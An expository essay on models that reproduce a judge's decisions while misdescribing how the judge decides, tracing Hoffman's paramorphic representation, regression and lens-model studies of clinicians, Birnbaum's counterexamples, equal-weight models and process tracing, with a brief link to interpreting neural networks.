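# When a model reproduces a system's decisions but misdescribes how it decides

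## Hoffman's warning about models of clinical judgment

A paramorphic representation is a model that predicts someone's judgments while leaving open whether it describes the process behind them. The psychologist Paul Hoffman introduced the term in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (1960) for equations that reproduce the ratings clinicians give their patients. More generally, fitting a model to the decisions of a person or machine provides evidence about what they decide, but may provide very little about how they decide it.

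A clinician uses test results, biographical data and symptoms to reach a diagnosis or a recommendation. If an equation returns the same judgments from the same information, what can we learn from it about the clinician?

Hoffman's answer depends on what he meant by a mental process. He set aside private experience because no observer can check an inference about it. He also considered physical events in the nervous system, which scientists might one day observe in enough detail, but in 1960 the techniques had revealed little about thinking. He settled on a third sense, in which the process is the functional relationship between the information a person receives and the judgment they make: "a set of intervening variables, nothing more." In this sense, an equation that predicts the judgments well describes the process almost by definition, and Hoffman took care to point out how much that definition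 leaves out.

### How to build an equation for a judge

The judge works from a set of cues, which are items of information such as test scores. Hoffman restricted the task so that every judge saw the same cues for every patient, and each cue was a number or an ordered category. This excluded interviews and general impressions. He accepted that these may matter in real diagnosis, but thought no experimenter could measure what they contributed.

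The psychologist Lewis Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, gives the recipe in its plainest form. A clinician rates a number of patients from the same list of cues. The researcher then runs a linear regression, a calculation that finds one weight for each cue, so that the weighted sum of the cues comes as close as possible to the ratings:

J′ = A₁X₁ + A₂X₂ + … + AₖXₖ

J′ is the predicted judgment, each X is the value of a cue and each A is its weight. The regression finds the weights that minimize the sum of squared errors. These weights are the judge's model. More generally, a model here is any rule that takes the information the decision-maker had and returns a predicted decision. The multiple correlation, R, measures how well the predicted ratings track the judge's actual ratings, with 1 for a perfect match. The method doesn't use the truth about the patients, so the equation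 could perfectly fit the ratings of a judge who was wrong about every patient.

Hoffman showed with a small example that the regression weights can badly misrepresent what the judge paid attention to. In the example, the ratings correlate .400 with a first cue and not at all with a second, and the two cues correlate .707 with each other. The regression then gives the first cue a weight of .800 and the second a weight of −.566. The second cue gets its weight only because it helps to cancel the part of the first that is unrelated to the ratings, so it would get the same weight even if the judge had never seen it.

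His remedy was the relative weight, which is a cue's regression weight multiplied by its correlation with the ratings and divided by R². In the example the relative weights are 1.000 and 0, as they should be. The remedy also works when the judge ignores a cue that correlates with one the judge uses. If someone estimates intelligence from high-school rating alone, and the profile also lists the father's IQ, which correlates with high-school rating, then the father's IQ will correlate with the estimates too. But its regression weight falls to zero when the regression includes both cues. Hoffman concluded that relative weights give "meaningful descriptions of the process of judgment" as far as the importance of each cue is concerned.

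All of this assumes a form for the equation, such as a weighted sum. Hoffman also considered what he called configurational models, in which cues may be multiplied together, so that the meaning of one score depends on another, or in which extreme scores may count for more than middling ones. Relative weights can rank the cues within any of these forms, but they don't help determine which form the judge uses.

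### Two formulas, one set of judgments

On the choice of form Hoffman was blunt. Even if prediction were perfect, "one cannot conclude that the mental process has been 'discovered'." He asked the reader to imagine a judge with two cues, X and Y, whose judgments the following equation predicts with 95% accuracy:

J′ = +√(X² + Y² + 2XY)

The expression under the root is (X + Y)², so the equation J′ = X + Y predicts the judgments exactly as well. This equation only adds two numbers, whereas the formula with the root squares both, doubles their product, adds the results and takes a root. The judgments are therefore no evidence that the judge followed one procedure rather than the other.

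The equality holds only when X + Y is zero or more, because a positive root cannot be negative. Hoffman did not spell out this condition. With X = 3 and Y = −5, the sum is −2 but the root is 2. Raw test scores that never fall below zero always meet the condition. Standard scores set the average at zero, so everyone below average has a negative score, and the two formulas would give different results for many patients.

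The two formulas in the example are a single function written in two ways, so within the range where they agree, data from more patients will not distinguish them. An intervention is a deliberate change to an input or an internal state, made to see how the output changes. Intervening on the cues would not help either, because raising X by two points changes both results by the same amount. To tell the procedures apart, a researcher would need a record of the steps in between or a way to disturb one of them. Hoffman wrote that the choice would require "different criteria" but did not say what they might be.

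Computer scientists now distinguish fidelity from faithfulness. Fidelity is how closely a model's outputs agree with those of the target system, the person or machine being modeled, on a stated set of inputs. Faithfulness is how accurately a description states the process that produced those outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, draw this distinction for explanations of language-processing software. (This is Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist.) They found that a good deal of work on testing explanations rests on an unstated assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They stated the assumption so that others could examine it, but did not defend it. Hoffman's pair of formulas, published sixty years earlier, is a counterexample. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be a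 matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies. That fits the clinical case, where an equation might be right about which cues a clinician used and wrong about how the clinician combined them.

The word "paramorphic" comes from mineralogy. A chemist who analyses a crystal and reports that it is calcium carbonate (CaCO₃) has described it correctly. A mineralogist who examines its optical properties and hardness may find that it is calcite or aragonite, which have the same formula but different crystal structures. The formula accounts for many of the crystal's properties but does not determine its structure. Strictly speaking, as Hoffman noted, the paramorph here is calcite that has formed from aragonite through a change in crystal structure. He borrowed the term loosely and admitted that the analogy might not be complete.

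The mineral analogy does capture Hoffman's view that a mathematical description of a judge can be useful, and even correct, but still incomplete. It is weaker in another respect, because CaCO₃ is the correct formula for both minerals, whereas an equation for a judge may contain operations that the judge never performs. Hoffman allowed for this when he wrote that nobody knows "how completely or how accurately" such an equation represents the underlying process.

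### Two judges of intelligence

Hoffman illustrated the method with a few judges from studies in Oregon. Two of them, Judges 15 and 18, estimated the intelligence of 100 people from profiles of nine cues. Several days later they rated the same profiles again, which let him measure how consistent each judge was.

| | Judge 15 | Judge 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between linear equation and ratings | .948 | .829 |
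| The same on a separate sample of profiles | .937 | .837 |
| Reliability (first ratings against second) | .876 | .836 |
| Fit after allowing for unreliability | 1.00+ | .907 |
| Consistent variation left unexplained | almost none | 17.7% |

The fourth row estimates how well the equation captures the stable part of a judge's ratings. No equation can predict the part that would come out differently next week, so researchers divide the fit by the square root of the reliability. For Judge 18 that is .829 divided by .914, or .907. The square of .907 is about .823, which leaves the 17.7% in the last row. For Judge 15 the result is slightly more than 1, which is impossible for a true correlation, but estimates of this kind overshoot when the fit is very close. Hoffman concluded that a weighted sum was quite sufficient for Judge 15 and less appropriate for Judge 18.

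He also wanted to know whether the judges could describe what they were doing. He thought that question was "probably unanswerable", so he asked a narrower one, whether a judge's own description matched the regression. Each judge divided 100 points among the cues to show how much each cue had mattered, and Hoffman compared the points with the relative weights from the regression equation. Judge 18's points agreed closely with the weights, but Judge 15's differed from them, most of all on three of the nine cues.

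So Judge 15, whose decisions the equation fitted almost perfectly, was the one whose self-description it matched less well. Judge 15 may have had poor insight. *A Circuitous Route to Bootstrapping Selection Procedures*, a later paper by Rorer, a colleague at the Oregon Research Institute, reports that most research on judgment found poor insight in people generally. But the comparison assesses the judge's self-description by using the regression as the standard. If the equation is paramorphic, Judge 15 could equally have described a real process whose decisions the equation reproduces in a different way. A very high R does not show which explanation is correct.

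### Psychologist D

Hoffman also discusses a counselling psychologist he calls D. D was one of five such psychologists whom H. T. Martin, a doctoral student, had interviewed at length about how they judged people's sociability from eight scales of a personality questionnaire. D said that for a high rating he looked for scores at least one standard deviation above average on two or more of three scales (exhibition, dominance and heterosexuality), along with a low score on abasement. He said the other four scales worked in pairs, deference with succorance (the wish for help and sympathy from others) and change with affiliation, and that a pair affected the rating only when both scores were extreme.

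Hoffman turned this account into an equation. He kept the first four scales as separate variables, multiplied the paired scales together to make two more, and transformed all six so that scores near the average counted for little and extreme ones for a lot. He then used regression to find the weights. The resulting equation correlated .88 with D's ratings and explained 77.44% of their variation. An ordinary linear equation, with no paired variables and no special treatment of extremes, did better, correlating .91 and explaining 82.81%. D had also given both of the paired variables more importance than they had in the regression. Hoffman remarked that people may like to think of themselves as "more complex than [they] actually" are.

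Hoffman may have been right about D, but these numbers only weakly support his conclusion. He himself called such generalizations from a single psychologist "perhaps reckless." He translated D's account into the six variables, but they leave parts of it out. For example, nothing in the equation corresponds to "at least two" scales out of three. A linear equation can also closely reproduce judgments that weren't made by adding. When Rorer had a computer make decisions by multiplying two cues together, a linear equation still reproduced them with a correlation of .88. A score of .91 is therefore about as compatible with D following a pattern as with D adding things up. The figures do support Hoffman's firmest statement about the comparison, which was that the complex equation showed no demonstrable gain over the simple one.

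### Why prediction was enough for Hoffman

Hoffman wrote that the existence of equivalent models "should not be a troublesome point." In his view, models exist to predict one set of events from another and to generate testable consequences, and a model that does this well gives a level of description that "suffices for scientific purposes." It need not resemble anything inside the organism, and he doubted that a resemblance would necessarily improve understanding of nature.

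That seems right for some of Hoffman's purposes. A researcher can predict a clinician's next hundred ratings equally well with X + Y, even if the clinician does something more roundabout. It is harder to reconcile with some of his other aims. He hoped to learn whether a graduate course makes students "configurational" in how they interpret case material, and whether a "linear" judge can be taught to be more complex. In both cases he treats the form of the best-fitting equation as a fact about the person, though his own example shows that this inference is invalid. Ten years later, Goldberg observed that researchers had used regression models, "probably somewhat inappropriately", to explain how clinicians combine cues, while hardly anyone disputed that the models predict well.

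The same question now arises for AI systems. Most of them are neural networks, programs that turn an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic, using numerical settings that come from training rather than from a programmer. The intermediate numbers a network computes for a given input are its activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that two networks with identical behaviour can compute in radically different ways. Researchers with access to a network can read and alter its activations far more easily than anyone can read or alter a clinician's brain, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they still often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared eleven language models on yes-or-no questions,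 removing one sentence at a time from the prompt. The median squared correlation between two models was .718 for their answers and .451 for the effects of the removals.

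## Why a wrong model can fit well and still be useful

Linear equations fit many rules that involve no adding, including the multiplying rule in Rorer's computer. The reasons are mostly arithmetic, and they also help explain why an equation that misdescribes how an expert decides can be worth using in place of the expert.

A linear equation is additive, meaning that each cue's contribution doesn't depend on the other cues. Two cues interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. An additive equation has no term for interactions, so it misdescribes any rule that contains them, but how much worse it fits as a result depends on the cases.

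### How addition imitates other rules

*Man-Computer Cooperation in Decisions Requiring Common Sense* (Yntema and Torgerson, 1961) proposed that people tell computers how they want decisions made and then let the computers make them. In its experiment, people learned to estimate the value of ellipses that differed in size, shape and shade. The experimenters set the value of each ellipse with the formula ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k are its values on the three dimensions. Every term is a product, so the effect of each dimension depends on the others. Yet *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports that the best linear equation correlates .97 with the true values.

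To see how this can happen, take a simpler rule that multiplies two cues, X and Y, which vary independently around the same average, m. Write each cue as the average plus a deviation, so that X = m + x and Y = m + y. Then

XY = m² + mx + my + xy

Only the last term is an interaction. If both cues have the same standard deviation, s (a measure of how far scores typically fall from the average), the best additive equation captures this share of the variation in XY:

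R² = 2m² / (2m² + s²)

For test scores with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, an additive equation has an R² of .98, so it would correlate .99 with a judge who only multiplied the scores. For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correlation is .93. With three cues, the same method gives .97, matching the figure in Dawes, if the ellipses had values from 1 to 6 on two dimensions and from 1 to 5 on the third.

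The formula also shows when the imitation fails. If the cues average zero, then m is zero and so is R², because raising X increases the product when Y is positive and decreases it when Y is negative, and the two effects cancel. Additive models do well when raising any cue never lowers the judgment, whatever the values of the other cues. Dawes called this condition "conditionally monotone." It is common in research on judgment partly because researchers code or recode the cues until each one has a consistent direction, as Dawes noted in an earlier report, *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972). For example, a researcher might replace a patient's temperature, which can be too high or too low, with its distance from normal.

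Positive correlations between cues make it harder to tell one model from another, even when both models only add the cues. Suppose one judge rates patients by X + 2Y and another by 2X + Y, with both cues on the same scale. If the cues are uncorrelated, the judges' ratings correlate .80. If the cues correlate .50, the ratings correlate .93, because patients who are high on one cue tend to be high on the other, and both judges rate them highly. If the cues correlate −.50, the ratings correlate only .50, because many patients are high on one cue and low on the other, and their ratings depend on which cue the judge weights more.

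Noise in the judgments hides the remaining difference. Hoffman's Judge 18 was inconsistent enough that even the judge's exact rule would correlate only about .91 with the ratings. If the rule were like the one for the ellipses, its additive imitation would reach about .89. With 100 profiles, chance commonly moves a correlation of that size by about .02. The two correlations would tend to move together, which makes them slightly easier to compare, but a researcher would still have very little evidence for choosing between the rule and its imitation.

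A wrong model can also fit well because of which cases were tested. Two rules can differ on many possible inputs and still agree on nearly all the inputs in a study, and only the inputs on which they disagree provide evidence for one over the other.

### Birnbaum's two tables

The true model need not fit better than its rivals, even with perfect data, as the psychologist Michael Birnbaum showed in *The Devil Rides Again* (1973). He was responding to researchers who had fitted an additive and a multiplicative equation to each judge's decisions and taken the one with the higher correlation as the better account of how the judge decided. Hillel Einhorn had found that the multiplicative equation fitted better for 32 of 37 people who ranked imaginary jobs, while Lewis Goldberg had found that the additive one fitted better for all 29 of a group of clinicians.

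Birnbaum made up two sets of error-free ratings. In the first, a clinician rates the neuroticism of 24 patients, one for each combination of two test scores.

| Second score | First score 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 18 | 21 | 24 | 27 | 30 | 33 | 36 |
| 2 | 20 | 22 | 24 | 26 | 28 | 30 | 32 | 34 |
| 3 | 25 | 26 | 27 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 | 32 |

These ratings come from a multiplicative rule, 30 + (X₁ − 6)(4 − X₂), where X₁ and X₂ are the two scores. But the additive regression correlates .930 with them, while the multiplicative regression that Einhorn used, Y = aX₁ᵇX₂ᶜ, correlates only .899. Anyone choosing between the two models by correlation would choose the additive one.

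The mistake would matter for individual patients. The best additive equation for this table is 15 + 2X₁ + 1.5X₂, so it always predicts a higher rating when the second score goes up. For a patient with a first score of 8, it predicts that raising the second score from 1 to 3 will increase the rating from 32.5 to 35.5, but in the table the rating falls from 36 to 32.

The second set of ratings has the opposite problem. Someone rates the attractiveness of jobs from two cues that each take the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The rating goes up by one point whenever either cue doubles, regardless of the other cue, so the data are perfectly additive. The linear regression correlates .933 with the ratings, but the multiplicative one, which is wrong, correlates .998.

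Both errors come from the scale values, the amounts that each level of a cue counts for in the judgment. The regressions use the numbers printed on the cues as the scale values. In the job ratings, the step from 8 to 16 counts exactly as much as the step from 1 to 2, but the linear regression treats it as eight times as large. The multiplicative regression takes logarithms of the cues, which happens to put them on the right scale. It also takes logarithms of the ratings, but this changes little because the ratings only run from 14 to 22, and a logarithm is almost a straight line over so short a range. Its better fit therefore comes from rescaling the cues and has nothing to do with multiplying. In the neuroticism ratings, the multiplicative regression sets the zero point of both scores at 0, but the zero points in the data are 6 and 4, and the second scale runs backwards. With those corrections,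 the multiplicative equation fits perfectly.

Birnbaum's remedy was functional measurement, which he took from the psychologist Norman Anderson. The researcher has the judge rate every combination of cue levels, then plots the ratings against one cue, with a separate curve for each level of the other. If the judgments are additive, the curves are parallel. If the judge multiplies, and the levels are correctly spaced along the axis, the curves are straight lines that meet at a point. When plotted, the three rows of the neuroticism table meet at 30, where the first score is 6. The researcher then tests whether the departure from parallel is more than noise, using an analysis of variance, which divides the variation in the ratings into a part for each cue and a part for their interaction. The method estimates the scale values from the ratings, so the researcher doesn't have to assume them beforehand.

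Examining where the models' predictions differ is more informative than computing a single correlation. Both models account for most of the variation in the neuroticism table. The interaction, which separates them, accounts for about 13%, and a correlation averages over all of the variation. Anderson and James Shanteau later discussed reasoning from such correlations in a 1977 paper, *Weak Inference with Linear Models*.

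Functional measurement, however, generally needs a full set of combinations of cue values, which records of real cases rarely contain. It also depends on the rating scale. If a judge's ratings stretch or compress their actual impressions, curves that should be parallel may not be, and curves that should not be parallel may be. Curves that cross are better evidence, as Birnbaum pointed out. In the neuroticism table, a higher second score goes with a higher rating when the first score is low and with a lower rating when it is high, and no order-preserving change to the ratings can remove that reversal. Even perfectly parallel curves establish only that the judgments are an additive function of the cues. Like Hoffman's two formulas, they don't show what steps the judge took.

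### A lender with two cutoffs

A judge who multiplies cue scores can let a very high score on one cue make up for a low score on another, at least when both scores are positive. Many institutions use rules that don't allow this. A lender might, for example, approve a loan only if two scores, each between 0 and 1, are both at least 0.5. If the scores are independent and spread evenly over that range, the lender approves a quarter of applicants.

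An analyst who sees only the scores and the decisions fits a sum rule, which approves an applicant when the two scores add up to at least some threshold. With the best threshold, 4/3, the rule agrees with the lender on 11 out of 12 applicants. It wrongly rejects 1 in 18 applicants, who pass both cutoffs but whose scores add up to less than 4/3, and wrongly approves 1 in 36, who have one very high score and one just under 0.5.

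A fidelity of 92% is less impressive given that a rule that rejected everyone would agree with the lender 75% of the time. The sum rule also rejects 22% of the applicants the lender would approve.

Using the sum rule as an explanation causes a bigger problem. Both the lender and the sum rule reject an applicant with scores of 0.6 and 0.45, so the model gets this case right. The applicant then asks what to change. Under the sum rule, a point on either score is worth the same, so raising the first score to 0.89 would be enough. But the lender would still reject the applicant, because the second score is still 0.45. The lender would accept the applicant if the second score rose to 0.5, but the sum rule would still give a rejection, because the total would be only 1.10.

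So the model predicts the lender's decision correctly but misdescribes the reason for it, and comparing their decisions can't reveal the error. Revealing it takes an intervention, such as sending the lender the same application with only the first score changed.

A model that matches a system perfectly on one set of inputs may not match it on another. Suppose the two scores always coincide, perhaps because both come from the same credit history. A sum rule with a threshold of 1 then agrees with the lender on every applicant. Testing more applicants of the same kind would not expose any difference, because nobody applies with scores such as 0.6 and 0.45, on which the two rules disagree. If the lender later moves, with its rule unchanged, to a market where the scores are independent, the sum rule's agreement with the lender drops from 100% to 75%, no better than rejecting everybody.

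### When the model predicts better than the judge

The lending analyst wanted to explain individual decisions. Someone who instead wants accurate predictions about patients or students may do better with the wrong model than with the expert it imitates.

The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model shows how this is possible. A judge cannot see the outcome directly, only cues to it. One regression predicts the judgments from the cues, and a second regression predicts the actual outcomes from the same cues. The lens model equation, in the form that Goldberg used in 1970, relates the two:

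rₐ = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

Here rₐ is the judge's validity, the correlation between the judgments and the outcomes. Rₑ measures how well a linear equation can predict the outcomes, and Rₛ measures how well one can predict the judgments. G is the correlation between the two equations' predictions, so it is high when the judge's weights rank the cases much as the best weights would. C is the correlation between the two equations' errors. It is positive if the judge responds to a real pattern that a weighted sum misses.

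Replacing the judge with the judge's own linear equation changes two things. Rₛ becomes 1, because the equation follows itself perfectly, and the second term disappears. The validity of the equation is therefore just G·Rₑ. It beats the judge when

G·Rₑ·(1 − Rₛ) > C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

A judge loses accuracy by departing from the weighted sum that models their decisions, for instance through boredom, tiredness or distraction, but gains accuracy from valid patterns that the sum leaves out. If the loss is larger than the gain, the equation is more accurate than the judge, even if it misdescribes how the judge decides.

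Goldberg tested this on a task that should have suited human judgment. The psychologist Paul Meehl had collected the profiles of 861 psychiatric patients whom clinics had diagnosed as either psychotic or neurotic. Each profile gave a patient's scores on 11 scales of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long questionnaire. Meehl chose the problem because clinicians believed that the two groups differed in their pattern of scores across the scales, so that adding up single scores should work badly. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists rated how psychotic each profile looked, and Goldberg fitted a linear equation to each psychologist's ratings without using the diagnoses.

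The clinicians had an average validity of .28, and their equations averaged .31. The equation did better than the clinician it modeled in 86% of cases. With Goldberg's average values, the left side of the inequality is about .07 and the right side about .05. The clinicians did pick up something that the equations missed, but it raised their validity by less than their inconsistency lowered it.

The result also held on new patients. When Goldberg fitted the equations to a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, they still outperformed the clinicians in 72% of the comparisons. But they did worse at one of the seven hospitals and clinics that supplied the profiles, where the average clinician scored .20 and the average equation .13.

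Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 clinicians for each patient. This composite had a validity of .35, better than the typical clinician or the typical equation. A linear equation fitted to the composite did slightly worse, at .33. This is expected if the equations helped mainly by removing noise. Averaging had already removed most of the noise, so replacing the composite with an equation brought little benefit and discarded whatever the clinicians jointly knew beyond a weighted sum.

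### Equal weights and random weights

Goldberg, and Dawes at first, thought that a judge's equation works because it extracts the judge's policy from variable behaviour. If so, its success would be some evidence that the weights describe the judge. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan then tried a comparison that undermines this. They fixed only the direction of each cue, so that higher scores counted in favour of the outcome, and drew the size of each weight at random. They made 10,000 such equations for each of five data sets. They also tried giving every cue the same weight, after putting the cues on a common scale. Dawes reports the average validities:

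| Task | Judges | Equations fitted to the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best possible linear equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Student grades, Illinois judges | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .69 |
| Student grades, Oregon judges | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .69 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .54 |
| Value of ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | .97 |

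Random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights on the first two tasks and clearly better on the next two. Equal weights beat the judges' weights on every task, though the judges' figure for the faculty ratings is based on only 23 students. The judges evidently knew which cues mattered and in which direction, but their exact weights added little accuracy and sometimes reduced it. An equation can therefore outperform a judge without capturing anything particular to that judge, so predictive success alone doesn't show that a model has found the expert's strategy.

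The explanation is what decision researchers call a flat maximum. Near the best set of weights, large changes in the weights change the predictions only slightly, much as X + 2Y and 2X + Y give similar ratings. A model with somewhat wrong weights can therefore still predict well, but the data can't identify the right weights, so the model may misdescribe how the system decides.

These models still depend on people. In a study by Einhorn that Dawes describes, expert doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, and then rated the overall severity. All the patients later died. The overall ratings had virtually no correlation with how long they survived, but a regression on the features the same doctors had coded did predict survival time. Dawes concluded that experts are much better at choosing and coding information than at combining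 it.

Dawes knew of one published exception, and like Birnbaum's tables, it depended on scale values. Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, using five financial ratios. On average, the officers were right about 74% of the firms and the linear equations fitted to their judgments were right about 72%, and 77% of the officers beat their equations. Many of the ratios were highly skewed, with a few extreme values. When Goldberg rescaled them and fitted the equations again, 72% of the equations beat their officers. The officers' judgments were the same in both analyses, so the change of scale alone reversed the result.

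### How general the advantage is

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected lens model results from 78 papers covering five decades. They analysed 259 task environments, each a particular judgment task under particular conditions, with almost 320,000 individual judgments. (The published version of 2008 covers 249.) The averages were:

| Quantity | Average |
|---|---|
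| Validity of the judges (rₐ) | .55 |
| Validity of their linear equations (G·Rₑ) | .64 |
| Match between judge's equation and best equation (G) | .81 |
| Linear predictability of the judge (Rₛ) | .80 |
| Linear predictability of the outcome (Rₑ) | .79 |
| Correlation between the leftovers (C) | .05 |

The equations' advantage was larger in Karelaia and Hogarth's averages than in Goldberg's study. It was greatest when the experimenter supplied the cues, when the judges had little expertise and when they had no opportunity to learn the task. Karelaia and Hogarth caution that only tests on new cases can properly establish how well such equations predict, and their averages mostly don't come from such tests.

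The low average for C is weak evidence that judges rarely know anything a weighted sum leaves out. Many of the experimental papers gave no value for C, and Karelaia and Hogarth entered it as zero, which they thought reasonable given how the experimenters had generated the outcomes. The average was .17 for experts, compared with .03 for novices. It was also higher when judges had to find or infer the cues themselves (.13) than when they received them (.03). Karelaia and Hogarth take this as a sign that the judges were using information missing from the researchers' equations. A linear equation for such a judge omits some of the cues and may also have the wrong form.

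Karelaia and Hogarth call Rₛ response consistency. It falls when a judge rates the same case differently on different days, but it also falls when a judge consistently follows a rule that isn't additive. The imaginary clinician in Birnbaum's first table would give each case the same rating every time and still have an Rₛ of .930. To separate noise from nonlinearity, researchers need the judge to rate the same cases twice, as Hoffman's judges did.

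### What the linear equations missed

Meehl's 861 profiles became the standard evidence that clinicians' judgments are close to linear. In 1971 Goldberg compared five models on them, and the linear model beat the multiplicative one for every clinician. In *Nonlinear Models of Clinical Judgment* (1995), the psychologist Yoav Ganzach applied a different kind of nonlinear model to the same judgments and found that it fitted them better than the linear model did.

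The new variable was scatter, which measures how much a patient's scores differ from one another within a profile. Ganzach (1998), in *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*, describes the two most useful versions, one for the scales associated with psychosis and one for those associated with neurosis. For each group, scatter is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the scores and their average. For example, one patient might score 70 on two of the psychotic scales while another scores 90 and 50. If their other scores are the same, an equation that weights the two scales equally gives both patients the same rating. But on those two scales, the second patient has a scatter of about 28 and the first has none, and clinicians tended to see profiles like the second as more psychotic.

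The clinicians had good reason to pay extra attention to the highest score in the group. Under the diagnostic system of the time, one strong psychotic symptom was enough for a diagnosis of psychosis, so a patient with clear signs of mania counted as psychotic even without any signs of paranoia.

Scatter also helped to predict the diagnoses themselves. No nonlinear rule had beaten Goldberg's simple sum of five scales. Ganzach added the two scatter measures to those scales, fitted the equation to one set of patients and tested it on another. Validity rose from .44 to .46, and from .41 to .45 with the two sets swapped. Across the 29 clinicians, those who gave more weight to scatter among the psychotic scales also tended to have a higher C (a correlation of .57). Goldberg's equations had therefore discarded at least some knowledge along with the noise.

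These gains are small, as expected from the arithmetic of additive models, and a clinic that only wanted predictions could reasonably ignore them. Ganzach replies that even a small gain can matter when the decisions affect a large population, and that nonlinear patterns may give some insight into causes. The gains are also interesting to anyone trying to describe the clinicians, because they reflect something about how clinicians read a profile that linear weights cannot express.

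Ganzach's result also shows that the linear model's success in Goldberg's comparison was weak evidence about how the clinicians decided. None of the four models it beat contained the pattern the clinicians were using. The scatter model may also misdescribe their method. A psychologist looking at a profile probably doesn't square the distances from an average and take a square root. A clinician who simply gave extra weight to the highest score would produce much the same ratings, and Ganzach himself interprets the scatter rules in roughly that way.

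## Testing models of human choice against records of the process

To find out how clinicians read a profile, researchers have to observe them while they decide. Process tracing means recording what happens during a decision, such as which information someone looks at and in what order. In *Process-tracing methods in decision making*, Schulte-Mecklenbeck, Johnson and colleagues (2017) define process data as any observations that unfold over time and come before the choice.

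The psychologist Benjamin Kleinmuntz used the simplest kind of record, tape recordings of clinical psychologists and neurologists thinking aloud as they made diagnoses. He turned the recordings into computer programs that imitated the clinicians. *Analyzing the Expert Judge* (Slovic, 1968) describes the programs as complex trees, in which the answer to one question determines the next question. The meaning of a score could therefore depend on what the program had already found, as in Hoffman's configurational models.

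Experts said that they used patterns, and Kleinmuntz's programs contained patterns, but other researchers found hardly any in experts' ratings. Slovic was unsure whether the judges weren't using patterns or the statistical methods were missing them. His own study suggests that the methods were at least part of the reason. Two stockbrokers rated 128 imaginary companies, each described by 11 factors such as dividend yield and sales volume. For Broker B, interactions between factors explained only 5% of the variation in the ratings. But variation depends on the square of an effect, so an effect a third as large as another explains only a ninth as much. When Slovic instead measured how far each effect moved the average rating, interactions made up 19% of the total in the same ratings. He also considered counting a factor's whole effect as configural if the factor took part in any interaction,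 which raised the share of variation from 5% to 85%.

The brokers' self-reports didn't settle the matter. Each broker divided 100 points among the factors, as Hoffman's judges had. Broker A's points were very close to the effect sizes and Broker B's were less close, but neither broker's points resembled the shares of variation. Slovic took this as a reason to prefer effect sizes, assuming that experts have some insight into their own weights. Hoffman had done the reverse, using the regression to check the self-descriptions.

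Slovic also showed Broker A graphs of three interactions between factors in his ratings and asked him to explain them. The broker gave a sensible reason for each. He said, for example, that a high dividend makes up for poor prospects when profit margins are falling, but suggests that the company isn't investing enough in growth when margins are rising. However, he gave these reasons after seeing the patterns. He had also given an elaborate reason for including each of the 11 factors, but only six of them had a significant effect of their own on his ratings.

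### A tree and a weighted sum for the same clinician

In 1979 Kleinmuntz, Hillel Einhorn and Don Kleinmuntz argued that regression and process tracing capture different aspects of the same judgment. An example shows how both can be right. Suppose a clinician first checks whether a patient has sign A. If the patient has it, the clinician checks for sign B and gives a rating of 3 if B is present and 2 if it isn't. If the patient doesn't have sign A, the clinician checks for sign C and gives a rating of 1 if C is present and 0 if it isn't.

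If each sign is present in half of patients, independently of the others, the best additive equation is

J′ = 2A + ½B + ½C

where each letter is 1 if the sign is present and 0 if it is absent. The equation correlates .95 with the ratings. It correctly shows that across all patients A matters four times as much as B or C, which matter equally. But the clinician never considers both B and C for the same patient, which the equation gives no hint of. A recording of the clinician at work would reveal it after a few patients, though it would take many more recordings to work out how much each sign matters overall.

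The two accounts conflict only if someone reads the equation as a claim that the clinician weighs three signs each time. Hogarth and Karelaia (2006), in *On heuristic and linear models of judgment*, cite the 1979 paper for the more modest reading, in which a linear model is a higher-level representation consistent with several underlying processes. To distinguish such processes, Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, recommend combining statistical models with verbal reports or eye movements, because strategies that produce identical outcomes may otherwise be impossible to tell apart.

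### What each kind of record can contradict

In the standard version of thinking aloud, people say whatever passes through their minds, and the researcher doesn't ask them to explain it. Suppose their choices fit prospect theory, in which people value gains and losses relative to a reference point and treat small probabilities as if they were larger. But suppose they hardly ever mention a reference point, a loss or a probability. Schulte-Mecklenbeck, Kühberger and Ranyard (2011), in *The role of process data in the development and testing*, suspect that most researchers would ignore the recordings and keep the theory. They consider this reasonable if the theory is only meant to predict choices, but not if it is also meant to explain how people make them.

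If people in the recordings never mentioned the steps the theory describes, that would still be weak evidence against it. People can report only what they are aware of, and the method works best when their thoughts are already in words, as in logic problems. Talking may also change how they decide, and many of the steps researchers want to observe happen faster than speech.

Records of information search don't depend on what people can put into words. In the computer program Mouselab, each piece of information is hidden behind a box on the screen, and the program records which boxes a person opens, in what order and for how long. If someone makes a choice without opening a particular box, a model in which its contents influenced that choice is wrong about the process, even if it predicted the choice. Opening a box is much weaker evidence that its contents influenced the choice, because a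 person can ignore what is in it. The layout of the boxes can also suggest a strategy. When Oswald Huber and colleagues gave people only a basic description of a risky decision and let them ask for more, they often didn't ask about probabilities and instead looked for ways to control the outcome. An experiment that puts a probability in every second box may therefore exaggerate how much people rely on probabilities.

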